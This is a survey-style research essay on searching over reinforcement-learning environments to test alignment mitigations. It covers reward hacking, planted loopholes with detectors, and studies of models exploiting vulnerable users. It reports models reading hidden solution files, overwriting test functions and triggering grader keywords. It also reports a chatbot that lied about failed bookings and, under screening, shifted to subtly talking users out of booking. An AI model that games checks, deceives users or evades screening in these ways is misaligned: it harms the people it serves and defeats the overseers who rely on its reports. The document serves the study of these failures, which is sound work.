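# Searching over training environments to stress-test alignment mitigations

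## What it means to search for an environment where a mitigation fails

An alignment mitigation is a change to an AI model's training meant to keep the model from learning unwanted behaviour, such as cheating on tests or flattering users, while it still learns the task. Developers usually develop a mitigation in one or a few training environments, and it may fail in others. Searching over training environments is a way to find these failures early. Researchers build or generate many environments, train a model with the mitigation in each, and look for the ones where the model still learns the unwanted behaviour.

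### Reinforcement learning and how it goes wrong

Most of the training at issue is reinforcement learning. For each prompt the language model writes several answers, a program or a second model scores them, and an update makes the better-scoring answers more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, gives the rule for GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common version of the method:

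$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all answers to the same prompt, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive $A_i$ makes the answer more likely. Suppose the model writes 16 answers and each either passes or fails. If four pass, each of the four gets an $A_i$ of about 1.7. If only one passes, it gets about 3.9. So if the only answer that passes on a hard problem used a trick, training reinforces it very strongly. The formula doesn't consider how an answer earned its reward, and as the review notes, GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including mistakes.

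An environment consists of the tasks, prompts, tools and reward rule that a model trains against. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built an environment from patients' medical questions. Each patient suggests a diagnosis, which is right half the time. The model receives a reward of 1.0 for matching a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient. The true reward would measure only medical accuracy, which is what the designers want. The proxy reward is the one used in training, and here it includes half a point for flattery. That half point is a loophole, a flaw that lets a model collect proxy reward without doing the task, and collecting reward this way is called reward hacking.

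The loophole is large, because a model that knows no medicine and always sides with the patient averages 0.75, earning 1.0 on half the questions and 0.5 on the rest. A model that ignores the suggestions has to answer about three in four questions correctly to match that.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) writes the gap between the true reward $r^{\star}$ and the proxy reward $\tilde{r}$ as $\Delta(x,y) = r^{\star}(x,y) - \tilde{r}(x,y)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the answer. In the medical example, siding with a mistaken patient has a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 0.5, so $\Delta = -0.5$. In the paper's account, reward hacking happens when training shifts a model towards answers that raise $\tilde{r}$ and lower $r^{\star}$.

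Many loopholes also arise by accident. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a large training run, counts 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. One public coding environment returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the official bug fix readable in the project's version history. Researchers also plant loopholes on purpose. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a game in which models grade their own answers and are rarely audited, and another in which a model can edit the field that holds its score.

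Some failures occur even when the reward has no flaw. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization. The model stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

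CoinRun generates its stages from adjustable parameters, and each setting of those parameters is a level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels was enough to make agents go for it far more reliably. A small change to an environment can decide whether the bad behaviour appears, which is the reason to search over environments.

### Some mitigations

Several mitigations rely on a monitor, which is a classifier or second model that flags the unwanted behaviour during training. A monitor penalty subtracts reward from flagged answers. Screening drops flagged answers from the update, so the model learns nothing from them.

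Inoculation prompting puts a request for the hack in the training prompt, so that the model does not hack later when nobody requests it. In deliberative alignment, a model reasons from written principles and is then trained on the good examples with the principles removed from the prompt. A comment under the forum post *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* sketches a version for reward hacking in which the model is told to think carefully about what the user intends, then trained by reinforcement learning with a judge that favours honest answers.

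*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proposes training on high-regret levels, where the model's reward falls furthest short of the best achievable. In the paper's running example, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in one corner of a maze. A mouse that just runs to that corner has high regret in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so training shifts towards those mazes.

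### The search in symbols

Take a base model $\pi_0$, a mitigation $M$ and an environment $\theta$. Training produces a policy, which is the model as it behaves afterwards:

$$\pi_{M,\theta,s} = \text{Train}(\pi_0, M, \theta, s)$$

The $s$ is the seed, the random starting number of the run. Let $F$ be a failure measure, for example the share of hacked answers the policy gives on fresh tasks. The search looks for

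$$\theta^{\star} = \arg\max_{\theta \in \Theta} \; \mathbb{E}_s\left[F(\pi_{M,\theta,s})\right]$$

where $\Theta$ is the set of allowed environments and $\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average over seeds. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues use $\theta$ for a single level. In this formula it covers the whole environment, mix of levels included.)

The value of the search depends almost entirely on the choice of $\Theta$ and $F$. If $\Theta$ is unrestricted, the search has a trivial answer, because an environment that rewards only the hack will probably defeat most mitigations, and finding it teaches us little. Wong and colleagues used only environments that never reward the hack more than the correct solution, which seems a sensible minimum restriction. It also helps if the environments in $\Theta$ contain the kinds of mistakes developers really make, such as the leaked test names in *Avalon-M1*.

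The value of $F$ depends on when it is measured and on which prompts. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested inoculation prompting on two small Qwen models, which used the loophole nearly 100% of the time during training but almost never once the extra sentence was removed from the prompt. The mitigation would therefore count as a complete failure if measured during training, but as close to a complete success if measured afterwards. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that tests can also miss failures in models fine-tuned on data that teaches misbehaviour. After three common mitigations, including inoculation prompting, the models could look fine on standard test questions but still become misaligned when a prompt resembled their training data or the inoculation prompt. A search that scores only generic prompts would miss these failures.

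### Two controls

A high value of $F$ is not enough to show that $M$ failed. The experiment also needs two more arms, or conditions.

- Train in the same environment without $M$. The model has to learn the bad behaviour, and show it clearly more often than the base model did before training. Otherwise there was nothing for $M$ to prevent.
- Remove the loophole and train again. Performance on the task has to rise. Otherwise honest work earned the model nothing, and the hack may have been the only thing in the environment to learn.

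Wong and colleagues use both, and also compare every mitigation with the untrained model. They say a good test environment should leave room for improvement once the loophole is gone. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) has a similar setup. Its environment contains 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which a model can beat by ending the program before any test runs. The control models train in a patched copy with every such loophole closed.

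The loophole-free arm tests whether the model can earn reward honestly, though people may be more tempted to skip it because it involves neither the hack nor the mitigation. If the tasks are too hard for the model, the loophole is its only source of reward, and the mitigation has to withstand all of the training pressure. A failure under those conditions is some evidence that the mitigation is weak, but little evidence about how it would perform in environments where a model can also make progress honestly.

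### A toy case

This table shows invented numbers for the share of hacked answers after training in three environments. The loophole-free control had acceptable results in all three.

| Environment | Without M | With M |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80% | 5% |
| Summarising | 80% | 60% |
| Arithmetic | 3% | 3% |

$M$ works in the coding environment but fails in the summarising environment, where the model learns the hack with or without $M$, and $M$ removes only a quarter of the hacking. The goal of a search is to find failures like this.

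The arithmetic environment doesn't show whether $M$ works, because the model hardly hacked in either arm. The hacking rate would have been 3% with a useless mitigation and might have been the same with a perfect one. The loophole may have been too hard to find, or the run too short.

It is easy to misclassify environments, such as arithmetic, where the model does not hack even without $M$. If arithmetic counts as a success, $M$ appears to work in two environments out of three, when the correct figure is one out of two. If failure means lack of improvement, the drops are 75, 20 and 0 percentage points, and a search for the smallest drop selects arithmetic as the worst failure. An automated search using that measure would accumulate environments like arithmetic unless it first excluded them.

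### How this differs from red-teaming

Ordinary red-teaming attacks a finished model. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) describes automated red-teaming as generating adversarial prompts by algorithm to draw out harmful behaviour. In *GPT-Red* (2026), the attacker can edit a tool's response or part of a local file while the target model is working on a task, but each attack is still scored on a model that already exists.

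A search over environments changes the environment before training, so it tests the training recipe rather than one model produced by it. Every trial therefore requires a training run, and the controls require more. Wong and colleagues trained a model of 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, for 400 steps of 256 answers in their medical environment, or about 102,000 answers per run. They repeated every experiment with ten seeds, so a single arm required roughly a million answers, whereas a red-teamer can try a new prompt by generating just one. *SimHack* (2026) tries to avoid some of this computation by predicting, from a few reference runs, when hacking will take hold in a run that has not started.

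In both kinds of testing, a failure found on one model probably won't always carry over to another. Attacks that *GPT-Red* found against one model did not always work on others, and there is no obvious reason to expect a mitigation that fails in an environment with one base model to fail there with the next.

### Mostly by hand, so far

Most published work varies environments by hand or along a few axes. Wong and colleagues built three environments, and IBM Research built four. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three environments from an earlier study and trained 11 models in each. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in one environment and more in the other two. To the researchers' knowledge, they were the first to systematically vary both the model and the environment.

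A single manual change to an environment can be enough to make a mitigation fail. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tests a mitigation that confines unwanted behaviour to one part of the network, which developers can then remove. Its small-scale tests use six toy environments, each with a monitor that catches some hacks and misses others. In an environment about addition, the researchers swapped the cases the monitor could detect with the ones it could not, and the model hacked about 60% of the time despite the mitigation. It is an open question how many more such changes a systematic search would find.

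Some related work already uses automated search. In training on high-regret levels, an adversary keeps picking the levels where the model does worst, but the experiments use small grid worlds and the search is itself the mitigation. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a "hack agent", an AI agent that probes coding environments for leaks. The developers patched what it found and reran it until it could no longer find a working exploit. This improves the environments but leaves open whether any mitigation would have worked in the original ones. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) plant loopholes whose use a program can detect, which gives a measure of failure that a search could use. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) keeps the failures fixed and has AI agents search over mitigations, 1,601 of them across all runs.

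The closest experiment is probably the one in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), where an AI agent searched for training data that would get past a monitor and still make a small model misaligned. The agent varied fine-tuning data rather than the tasks and rewards of a reinforcement learning environment. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published the full version, an automated search over such environments with a given mitigation applied in every training run and both controls run alongside.

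## Features of a training environment that change what the model learns

A search over environments needs a list of settings to vary. Most of an environment's many settings probably make little difference, so it makes sense to start from experiments that changed one or a few and recorded what the model learned. The most useful of these for harmful behaviour towards users is the study by Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens.

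### Eleven models in three environments

Eshuijs and colleagues adapted environments that Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) built for *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In Therapy Talk, a therapy chatbot talks to users about problems such as drinking. In Action Advice, a general-purpose chatbot advises people who are thinking of starting a harmful habit. In the third environment, users ask political questions. A second model plays the user and rates each answer from 1 to 10, and this rating is the proxy reward.

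Half of the users are "gameable", meaning they give high ratings to answers that encourage a bad habit or echo their politics. The other half give ratings close to the true reward. The chatbot's prompt contains enough information to tell the two groups apart. In Therapy Talk, the prompt includes notes on the user's character, such as that the user finds comfort in being told what to do. In the other two environments, only the writing style differs, and gameable users sound more eager for approval or more set in their views.

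A separate judge model scored each answer from 1 to 10 for how far it encouraged the harmful behaviour or sided with the user's politics. The researchers call this score HEX, for harmful exploitation, and measure the difference between the two groups at each training step $t$:

$$\text{HEX}_{\text{gap}}(t) = \text{HEX}_{G}(t) - \text{HEX}_{NG}(t)$$

$G$ stands for gameable users and $NG$ for the rest. A model that averages 6 with gameable users and 2 with the others has a gap of 4. For each run, the researchers smoothed the scores over ten steps and kept the largest gap. This measure detects selective exploitation, so a chatbot that encouraged everybody to drink would have a gap near zero, and a search that used the gap as its only failure measure would miss it.

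The 11 chat models had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Yi families. Each trained with GRPO for 300 steps in each environment, with three seeds. The table gives rank correlations between the largest HEX gap and three properties of the models. A value of +1 would mean models with more of the property always exploited gameable users more.

| Property of the model | Therapy Talk | Action Advice | Political questions |
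|---|---|---|---|
| Size | −0.84 | +0.81 | +0.72 |
| General capability | −0.63 | +0.90 | +0.76 |
| Sycophancy benchmark (higher is safer) | +0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |

Therapy Talk is the one environment where larger models exploited vulnerable users less. The results in the first two columns hold up well when any one model is left out. The political result is less robust: leaving out one model at a time gave correlations with size between 0.12 and 0.56, which are hard to reconcile with the expected scatter around 0.72.

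Therapy Talk and Action Advice are very similar tasks, which makes the reversal surprising. To find its cause, the researchers made three cumulative changes to Action Advice. First, they gave the chatbot the role of a therapist, and the positive correlation between size and exploitation disappeared. Then they wrote the user's vulnerable traits into the prompt, which moved the correlation slightly towards the Therapy Talk result, with a lot of noise. Finally, they drew all user messages from the same pool, so that writing style no longer revealed which users were gameable. The correlations came close to those in Therapy Talk only after this third change.

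The researchers' explanation is that larger models respond better to explicit warning signs, such as a therapist's role or a stated vulnerability, but are also better at noticing and exploiting an approval-seeking tone. Because the changes were cumulative, the experiment doesn't show what removing the style cue alone would do.

A few lines of prompt text decided whether increasing model size helped or hurt, which is useful for a search because such lines are easy to vary. Since size can hurt, a search using only a small model could discard the environments in which a larger model would behave worst.

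Most existing safety tests would not have helped choose the environments. Of seven benchmarks, only the sycophancy benchmark (which tests whether a model tells users what they want to hear) strongly predicted exploitation, and only in Action Advice. A discrimination benchmark correlated with exploitation in two environments, positively in one and negatively in the other.

The environments also differ in how much the reward depends on giving the harmful answer. Among answers to gameable users, the HEX score alone explained 65% of the variation in reward for the political questions, 29% in Action Advice and 5% in Therapy Talk. The 5% may partly reflect how few harmful answers the models wrote in Therapy Talk. In both advice environments, a chatbot could also raise its rating by asking the user harmless questions. An environment where a model can also earn high reward safely is a fairer test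 of a mitigation, for the same reason that the loophole-free control matters.

### What the model already does before training

GRPO is on-policy, so the model learns only from answers it has just written and can't be rewarded for one it never gives. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that safety training therefore acts as a buffer by making harmful answers too rare for reinforcement learning to pick up. They tested this with two 7-billion-parameter base models with no safety training. Both reached high HEX gaps in Therapy Talk, comparable to those of the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size as the base models showed little or no exploitation.

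They also say that off-policy training, which uses answers that don't come from the model being trained, bypasses the buffer. This is a hypothesis, since all of their runs used GRPO. Their main comparison is with Williams and colleagues, who sampled 160 conversations per round and trained only on the ten best and ten worst. This selection lets a single unusual harmful answer into the training data if it scores well. But those conversations also came from the model being trained, and the two studies differ in other ways.

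The buffer is hard to detect in advance. The Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started Therapy Talk with a gap of zero, but the 4-billion-parameter model's gap rose sharply halfway through training and ended higher than the gaps of the two even smaller Qwen models.

A model's earlier training data can matter as much as its size. In *Countdown-Code*, only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which showed a hack. These models still almost never hacked at the start of reinforcement learning, but they learned to within 100 steps, and two of them peaked at hacking rates of 80 to 90%. A search should therefore vary the base model $\pi_0$, or at least report which one it used.

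How often the model already produces a hack also affects how quickly training finds it. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which a model with 1 billion parameters writes short texts and secretly earns extra reward for using a certain word. The reward is

$$r = (1-w)\, r_{\text{visible}} + w\, r_{\text{hidden}}$$

where $r_{\text{visible}}$ scores the stated task, $r_{\text{hidden}}$ is 1 if the word appears and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is the weight of the hidden part. For a story about an ancient forest, the company tried six words, each in a separate run. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8% of stories before training and in half of them after 11 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100. Rarity delayed the hack but didn't prevent it.

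This pattern probably holds only when everything else stays the same. *SimHack* reports 325 training runs on programming problems, with models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In one of its two loopholes, the prompt says that a function called run_tests() will check the solution but never shows that function, so the model can write its own. *SimHack* defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the answers hack. Models that hacked more before training did not always reach that point sooner.

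Onset also depended on how the training was set up. More answers per prompt could bring it forward, because a hack that appears in 0.5% of answers has about an 8% chance of appearing at least once among 16 answers and a 27% chance among 64. Starting with easy problems also tended to bring it forward, possibly because the hard problems then come at the end, where correct answers are too rare to compete with the hack. Four task orders chosen with the help of a simulator delayed onset by 97% on average compared with four ordinary ones.

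The number of answers per prompt and the learning rate are strictly part of the training method rather than the environment, but a search has to fix them or vary them on purpose. With few answers per prompt, a run may end before the model learns the hack.

### Errors in the reward

The most direct feature to vary is how the reward goes wrong. *Checking the Checkers* distinguishes random errors, which don't depend on what the model wrote, from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the answer, such as a keyword. A model can learn to trigger only the systematic errors.

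Let $\rho^{+}$ be the chance that a checker accepts a wrong answer and $\rho^{-}$ the chance that it rejects a correct one. With purely random errors, a correct answer earns an average reward of $1-\rho^{-}$ and a wrong answer earns $\rho^{+}$. The advantage of being correct is

$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

If both error rates are 20%, $J$ is 0.6. Correct answers still get more reward on average than incorrect ones, so training should go in the right direction, but with a weaker signal.

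Systematic errors in a checker can be much worse than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums of decimal numbers and planted errors in the checker. Random errors only delayed learning, as did rejecting correct answers in a certain format. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models stopped improving early. When the word was "python", their accuracy fell to almost zero. They had learned to write Python-like code, which they couldn't run, and to make up its output.

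To explain the difference, the researchers define a conditional advantage for a pattern $k$:

$$C(k) = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{y_i \in S_k} A^{*}(y_i)$$

$S_k$ is the set of answers that contain the pattern, and $A^{*}(y_i)$ is the GRPO advantage that answer $y_i$ would get from a perfect checker. For example, if the model writes four answers and two are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. $C(k)$ is then −1 if the pattern appears only in the two wrong answers, and 0 if it appears in one correct answer and one wrong answer.

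Patterns that were common before training led to collapse if their $C(k)$ was negative and usually to a plateau if it was positive. Rare patterns tended to fade if their $C(k)$ was negative, but could still spread along with the correct answers if it was positive.

Both quantities come from samples of the untrained model. The researchers used 10,240 answers, roughly as many as 40 steps of their 500-step training runs would generate. A search could use the two quantities to rank possible loopholes before training on any of them. However, the evidence comes from one arithmetic task with planted errors, and computing $C(k)$ requires a checker that is always right.

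Overall error rates are a worse guide. In another test, the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one. The researchers then halved that range so that it covered only answers that were too high, or only answers that were too low. The halved range accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but did more damage, probably because it pushed the model steadily in one direction.

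Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) use a related method to predict when training will cause a different failure, making a model's written reasoning uninformative. They classify pairs of reward terms as aligned, orthogonal or in conflict, but acknowledge that many pairs are hard to classify. In a search, the scheme would therefore be more useful for choosing a first batch of environments than for ruling any out.

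Errors that nobody planted may have different effects from planted ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on simple Python problems whose original tests, about three per problem, let some wrong programs through. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per problem and counted those that passed the original tests but failed a much larger set. This audit took little compute and predicted well which problems would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

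However, the share of rewarded wrong programs did not grow over 400 steps. In the main experiment, models trained on the weak tests finished only 0.2 percentage points behind models trained on the larger set. Zhang thinks training mostly selected mistakes that the models already made. The wrong programs also varied a lot from problem to problem, so there may have been no general trick to learn. If so, a search should favour loopholes that work across many tasks.

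The kind of mistake in the reward also mattered in older work. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments, and the true reward fell in five of the nine cases. It fell in three of the four cases where the flawed reward replaced one goal with another, such as short commutes with high average speed, but in only one of the four where the goals were right but weighted wrongly.

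In four of the five cases the change was abrupt. Small networks controlling cars on a slip road learned to merge into the traffic. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the cars on the slip road instead, which kept the average speed high and left those passengers stuck. A search that used a model just below such a size threshold would miss the problem.

### How the task and the prompt compete with the hack

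A hack spreads more easily when the model has no other way to raise its reward. Prime Intellect asked the same model to write texts that followed a list of rules on things like sentence length, with "silver" as the hidden word. When the visible score was the average over all the rules, "silver" appeared in half of the answers after 58 steps. When the model had to satisfy every rule to score at all, reaching that level took 38 steps, because the model almost never satisfied them all and could otherwise earn reward only from the hidden word. With seven rules and a score that could rise gradually, it took 77 steps. Problem difficulty has a similar effect.

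Adding rules to patch loopholes can backfire. In one case, the company banned words containing the letter "v", which rules out "silver". The ban made the visible task harder, and the model used "silver" even more.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which adapts a set of simple grid puzzles for language models, identifies a related problem as the cause: a model that is competent from the start settles on a strategy that earns some reward before it discovers the safe one.

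Instructions in the prompt don't have a consistent effect. In Prime Intellect's runs, telling the model not to write about metals or metallic colours brought the hack forward from step 64 to step 41. The effect was smaller in a model with 3 billion parameters. The company suspects that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely. These appear to be single runs, so I wouldn't rely on the exact numbers.

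Roth and colleagues tested five models that were already trained by having them play text games. Forbidding hacks reduced hacking in all five but didn't eliminate it, and threatening to replace the model had little effect. Memory made a bigger difference. When models remembered their earlier games, those that had hacked once almost always hacked again. Because the study didn't train the models, these results are only a hint about what to vary in a training environment.

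### When the same mitigation works in one environment and fails in another

Most of these experiments changed the environment without applying a mitigation, so they are relevant only to the first control. Two of the studies also tested a mitigation.

Williams and colleagues used a judge model to screen out harmful conversations before training. In their booking environment, the chatbot's booking tool fails and the user can't see the error. Without screening, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Screening stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder for the judge to recognise. The environment made this possible by allowing a subtler version of the same behaviour. A failure measure that counted only lies would have scored the result as a success.

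The model was also trained in Therapy Talk with different shares of gameable users. Even when they made up only 2% of users, it learned to pick them out and encourage their bad habits, while treating everyone else properly. The share of gameable users is therefore a good setting to search over, because an average over all users would barely show the problem.

Egashira and colleagues tried mixing an accurate checker into training. When the faulty checker alone caused performance to plateau, using the accurate one every tenth step mostly restored it. The same schedule only slowed the decline when the faulty checker caused a collapse, and preventing the collapse required the accurate checker every second step. Someone who tested this mitigation only on plateaus would therefore greatly underestimate how often the accurate checker is needed. In most cases the models kept using the trigger word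 but learned to combine it with correct answers.

The table lists the features with the best evidence so far.

| Feature | What it changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Role given to the model | Whether larger models exploit users more | Eshuijs and colleagues: 11 models, changes to one environment |
| Signs that a user is vulnerable | Whether the model responds with care or exploits the user | Eshuijs and colleagues: same experiment, noisier result |
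| Share of vulnerable users | How visible the harm is in averages; 2% was enough for targeting | Williams and colleagues: one environment |
| Room for a subtler version of the behaviour | Whether screening removes the behaviour or shifts it | Williams and colleagues: booking environment |
| Earlier training of the model | Whether reinforcement learning finds the hack | *Countdown-Code*: eight models; Eshuijs and colleagues: two base models |
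| How common the hack is at the start | How soon it spreads | Prime Intellect: six words, one small model; *SimHack* found no simple rule across models |
| Task order and answers per prompt | How soon hacking takes over | *SimHack*: 325 runs, programming only |
| Pattern of checker errors | Delay, plateau or collapse | Egashira and colleagues: two models, arithmetic |
| Weak tests | Which tasks reward wrong programs; little effect on final ability | Zhang: three small models |
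| Kind of mistake in the reward | Whether true reward falls, sometimes abruptly with size | Pan and colleagues: nine rewards, no language models |
| Scoring rule and added constraints | Whether honest work can compete with the hack | Prime Intellect: one small model |
| Instructions against hacking | Less hacking in finished models, earlier hacking in some training runs | Roth and colleagues: five models; Prime Intellect: two small models |

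## Generating environments and planting loopholes that can be checked

To vary features like these, researchers need many environments and a reliable way to tell whether the model cheated in each one. They can create the environments with generators, and detect cheating by planting a loophole and adding a program that records when the model uses it.

### From mazes to text tasks

In procedural generation, a program builds the levels. To build a maze, it draws a random seed (separate from the training run's seed), which sets the parameters, for example a 13-by-13 grid with walls on 30% of the squares. The program then places the walls, the start and the exit. A solver explores outwards from the start, and if it runs out of new squares before reaching the exit, the program discards the maze and draws another seed. The same seed always produces the same maze, so researchers can train with and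 without a mitigation on identical levels.

The method was common in games before it spread to language models. CoinRun builds its platform stages this way, and studies of goal misgeneralization also use generated mazes. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 generators for text tasks such as algebra, graph problems and logic puzzles, each with a program that checks the answers. Their settings control difficulty, structure and style. Style includes details such as variable names and number formats, which don't affect difficulty. A search should still vary style, since the wording of a prompt can change what a model learns.

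Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, define an environment as three parts:

$$E = (I, \mathcal{P}, R)$$

Each environment has a text template $I$, a generator $\mathcal{P}$ that fills it in, and a verifier $R$ that scores the answer. In the sorting environment, $\mathcal{P}$ draws a random list of numbers and $R$ compares the model's answer with the output of a sorting program. Some of the 400 environments the researchers wrote need no solver. To make a Sudoku, the generator blanks out cells in a completed grid, so a solution must exist, and the verifier only has to check that the answer follows the rules.

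*RLVE* starts training on the easiest problems and adds a harder level whenever the model solves at least 90% of the hardest ones so far. In an environment with a loophole, hacked answers would count as correct, so the difficulty could keep rising and honest answers could earn less and less reward. It would be safer to keep the difficulty fixed or to count only honest answers when deciding whether to raise it.

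Both libraries are meant to have checkers without flaws, so researchers can't use them to test a mitigation against reward hacking until somebody adds a loophole. The original checker can then measure the true reward.

Realistic tasks also need files, websites and test suites, which take a long time to write by hand. Several projects in 2026 had language models write them, but the raw output is often broken. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), only 48.6% of the tasks in unverified web environments could be completed within a set limit. Models trained on these environments did poorly because many of their failures came from faults in the environment.

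The usual safeguard is to require a working solution. In *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), an AI agent writes a script that completes each command-line task. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) accepts an environment for training only if its reference solution earns full reward under the generated tests. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) pairs every web task with a program that first simulates the task. *AutoGym* (2026) builds the environment and verifier from a blueprint of the valid solutions and the checks.

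A working solution is weaker evidence that a task can be solved as intended if the environment has a loophole, because the solver may have used the loophole. The solver should therefore work in a copy without it.

### Planting a loophole with a detector

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth and colleagues put a wrapper around an existing environment. Everything the model does passes through the wrapper, which offers extra actions and contains the planted hacks. Each hack has a detection rule:

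$$h(\text{obs}, a) \in \{0, 1\}$$

The value is 1 exactly when action $a$, taken after observation $\text{obs}$, triggers the hack. The original reward rule stays in place, and nobody has to judge a transcript.

Their wrapper is a mock file system with commands for listing, reading, moving, writing and encrypting files. They added it to 21 text games from the TextArena collection and tested 12 models.

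| Loophole | Games | What the detector flags | Average hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | 13 single-player games | Opening a file that contains the answer | 12.7% |
| Bug in the game's code | 5 of those 13 | Using the bug; in Wordle, the game fills up short guesses with letters of the secret word | 34.8% |
| Opponent's instructions | 8 two-player games | Opening a file that contains them | 17.5% |
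| Opponent's input | The same 8 | Writing text that the opponent will then read | 3.8% |

Each rate is the share of trajectories, each three games in a row, with at least one hack. Averaged over the four loopholes, the rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's behaviour with one loophole poorly predicted its behaviour with another. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited bugs in 28% of trajectories. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited bugs in only 8% but tampered with its opponent's input in 31%, a hack that seven of the 12 models never used. The bug rates come from only 25 trajectories per model, so small differences between them mean little. Still, a search that plants only one kind of loophole could easily miss failures.

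*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) extended the method to 89 command-line tasks. A script copies each task's solution and tests into a folder named "admin", and a file watcher logs every access. With no warning in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of tasks. A vague warning to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and an explicit ban on solution and test files reduced it to zero. With the vague warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8%. In one run, GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents but reasoned that running the scripts might still be allowed.

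The script that plants the folder works on any task in the Harbor format. *LiteCoder-Terminal* generates its tasks in the same format, so generating tasks and planting loopholes in them should take almost no manual work.

The detector flags only the planted hacks, so a model that beats a task through some other weakness counts as honest. The researchers therefore call their rates a lower bound, but this holds only if every access to the folder is a hack. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the test file, told the user so in its final report and offered to redo the task without it. The detector flags this just as it would flag secretly copying the solution. A failure measure for a search might need to treat the two differently.

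### Loopholes that nobody planted

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) copies common weaknesses of real test setups, such as grading scripts stored next to the task files, rather than deliberately adding exploits. Its tasks involve cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up programs and rebuilding damaged datasets. It detects hacks by applying fixed rules to the record of commands and file changes. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms.

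Across 13 models, none newer than 2025, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. Its later training relied mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero's used reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning encouraged hacking, although the two training pipelines also differ in other ways.

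Thaman also linked tasks into chains in which each step needs the previous step's output. Hacking was rare in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately at three and four, jumped at five, and then levelled off. The fifth step is the first one graded on data hidden from the model, so the model can no longer check its own work. Thaman thinks this explains the jump. If so, chain length may matter less than the hidden check, and a search should vary the two separately.

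Hardening the environment cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (from 83.2% to 82.8%). The hardened version protects the grader, restricts file access, randomizes intermediate outputs and verifies each step. Protecting the grader was the most effective single measure, reducing the rate to 3.8%. The initial 6.5% is higher than the 4.6% average of the 13 published rates, possibly because it includes chained tasks.

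A search could use a hardened copy as the loophole-free control. The benchmark also has more difficult versions of its tasks with the same loopholes. On these, the hacking rate rose from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero. If a model never hacks in an environment, making the tasks more difficult may be enough to elicit hacking.

Unplanned loopholes are more realistic than planted ones, but somebody has to find them. Asking a language model is unreliable. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a model judged whether tests would block a known exploit. It answered yes in 61 cases that could be checked by running the tests, and it was wrong in 30 of them.

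### Scenarios written by language models

Behaviour such as deceiving a customer or leaking patient records is hard to study in a puzzle, so researchers often have a language model write a scenario and a second model critique it.

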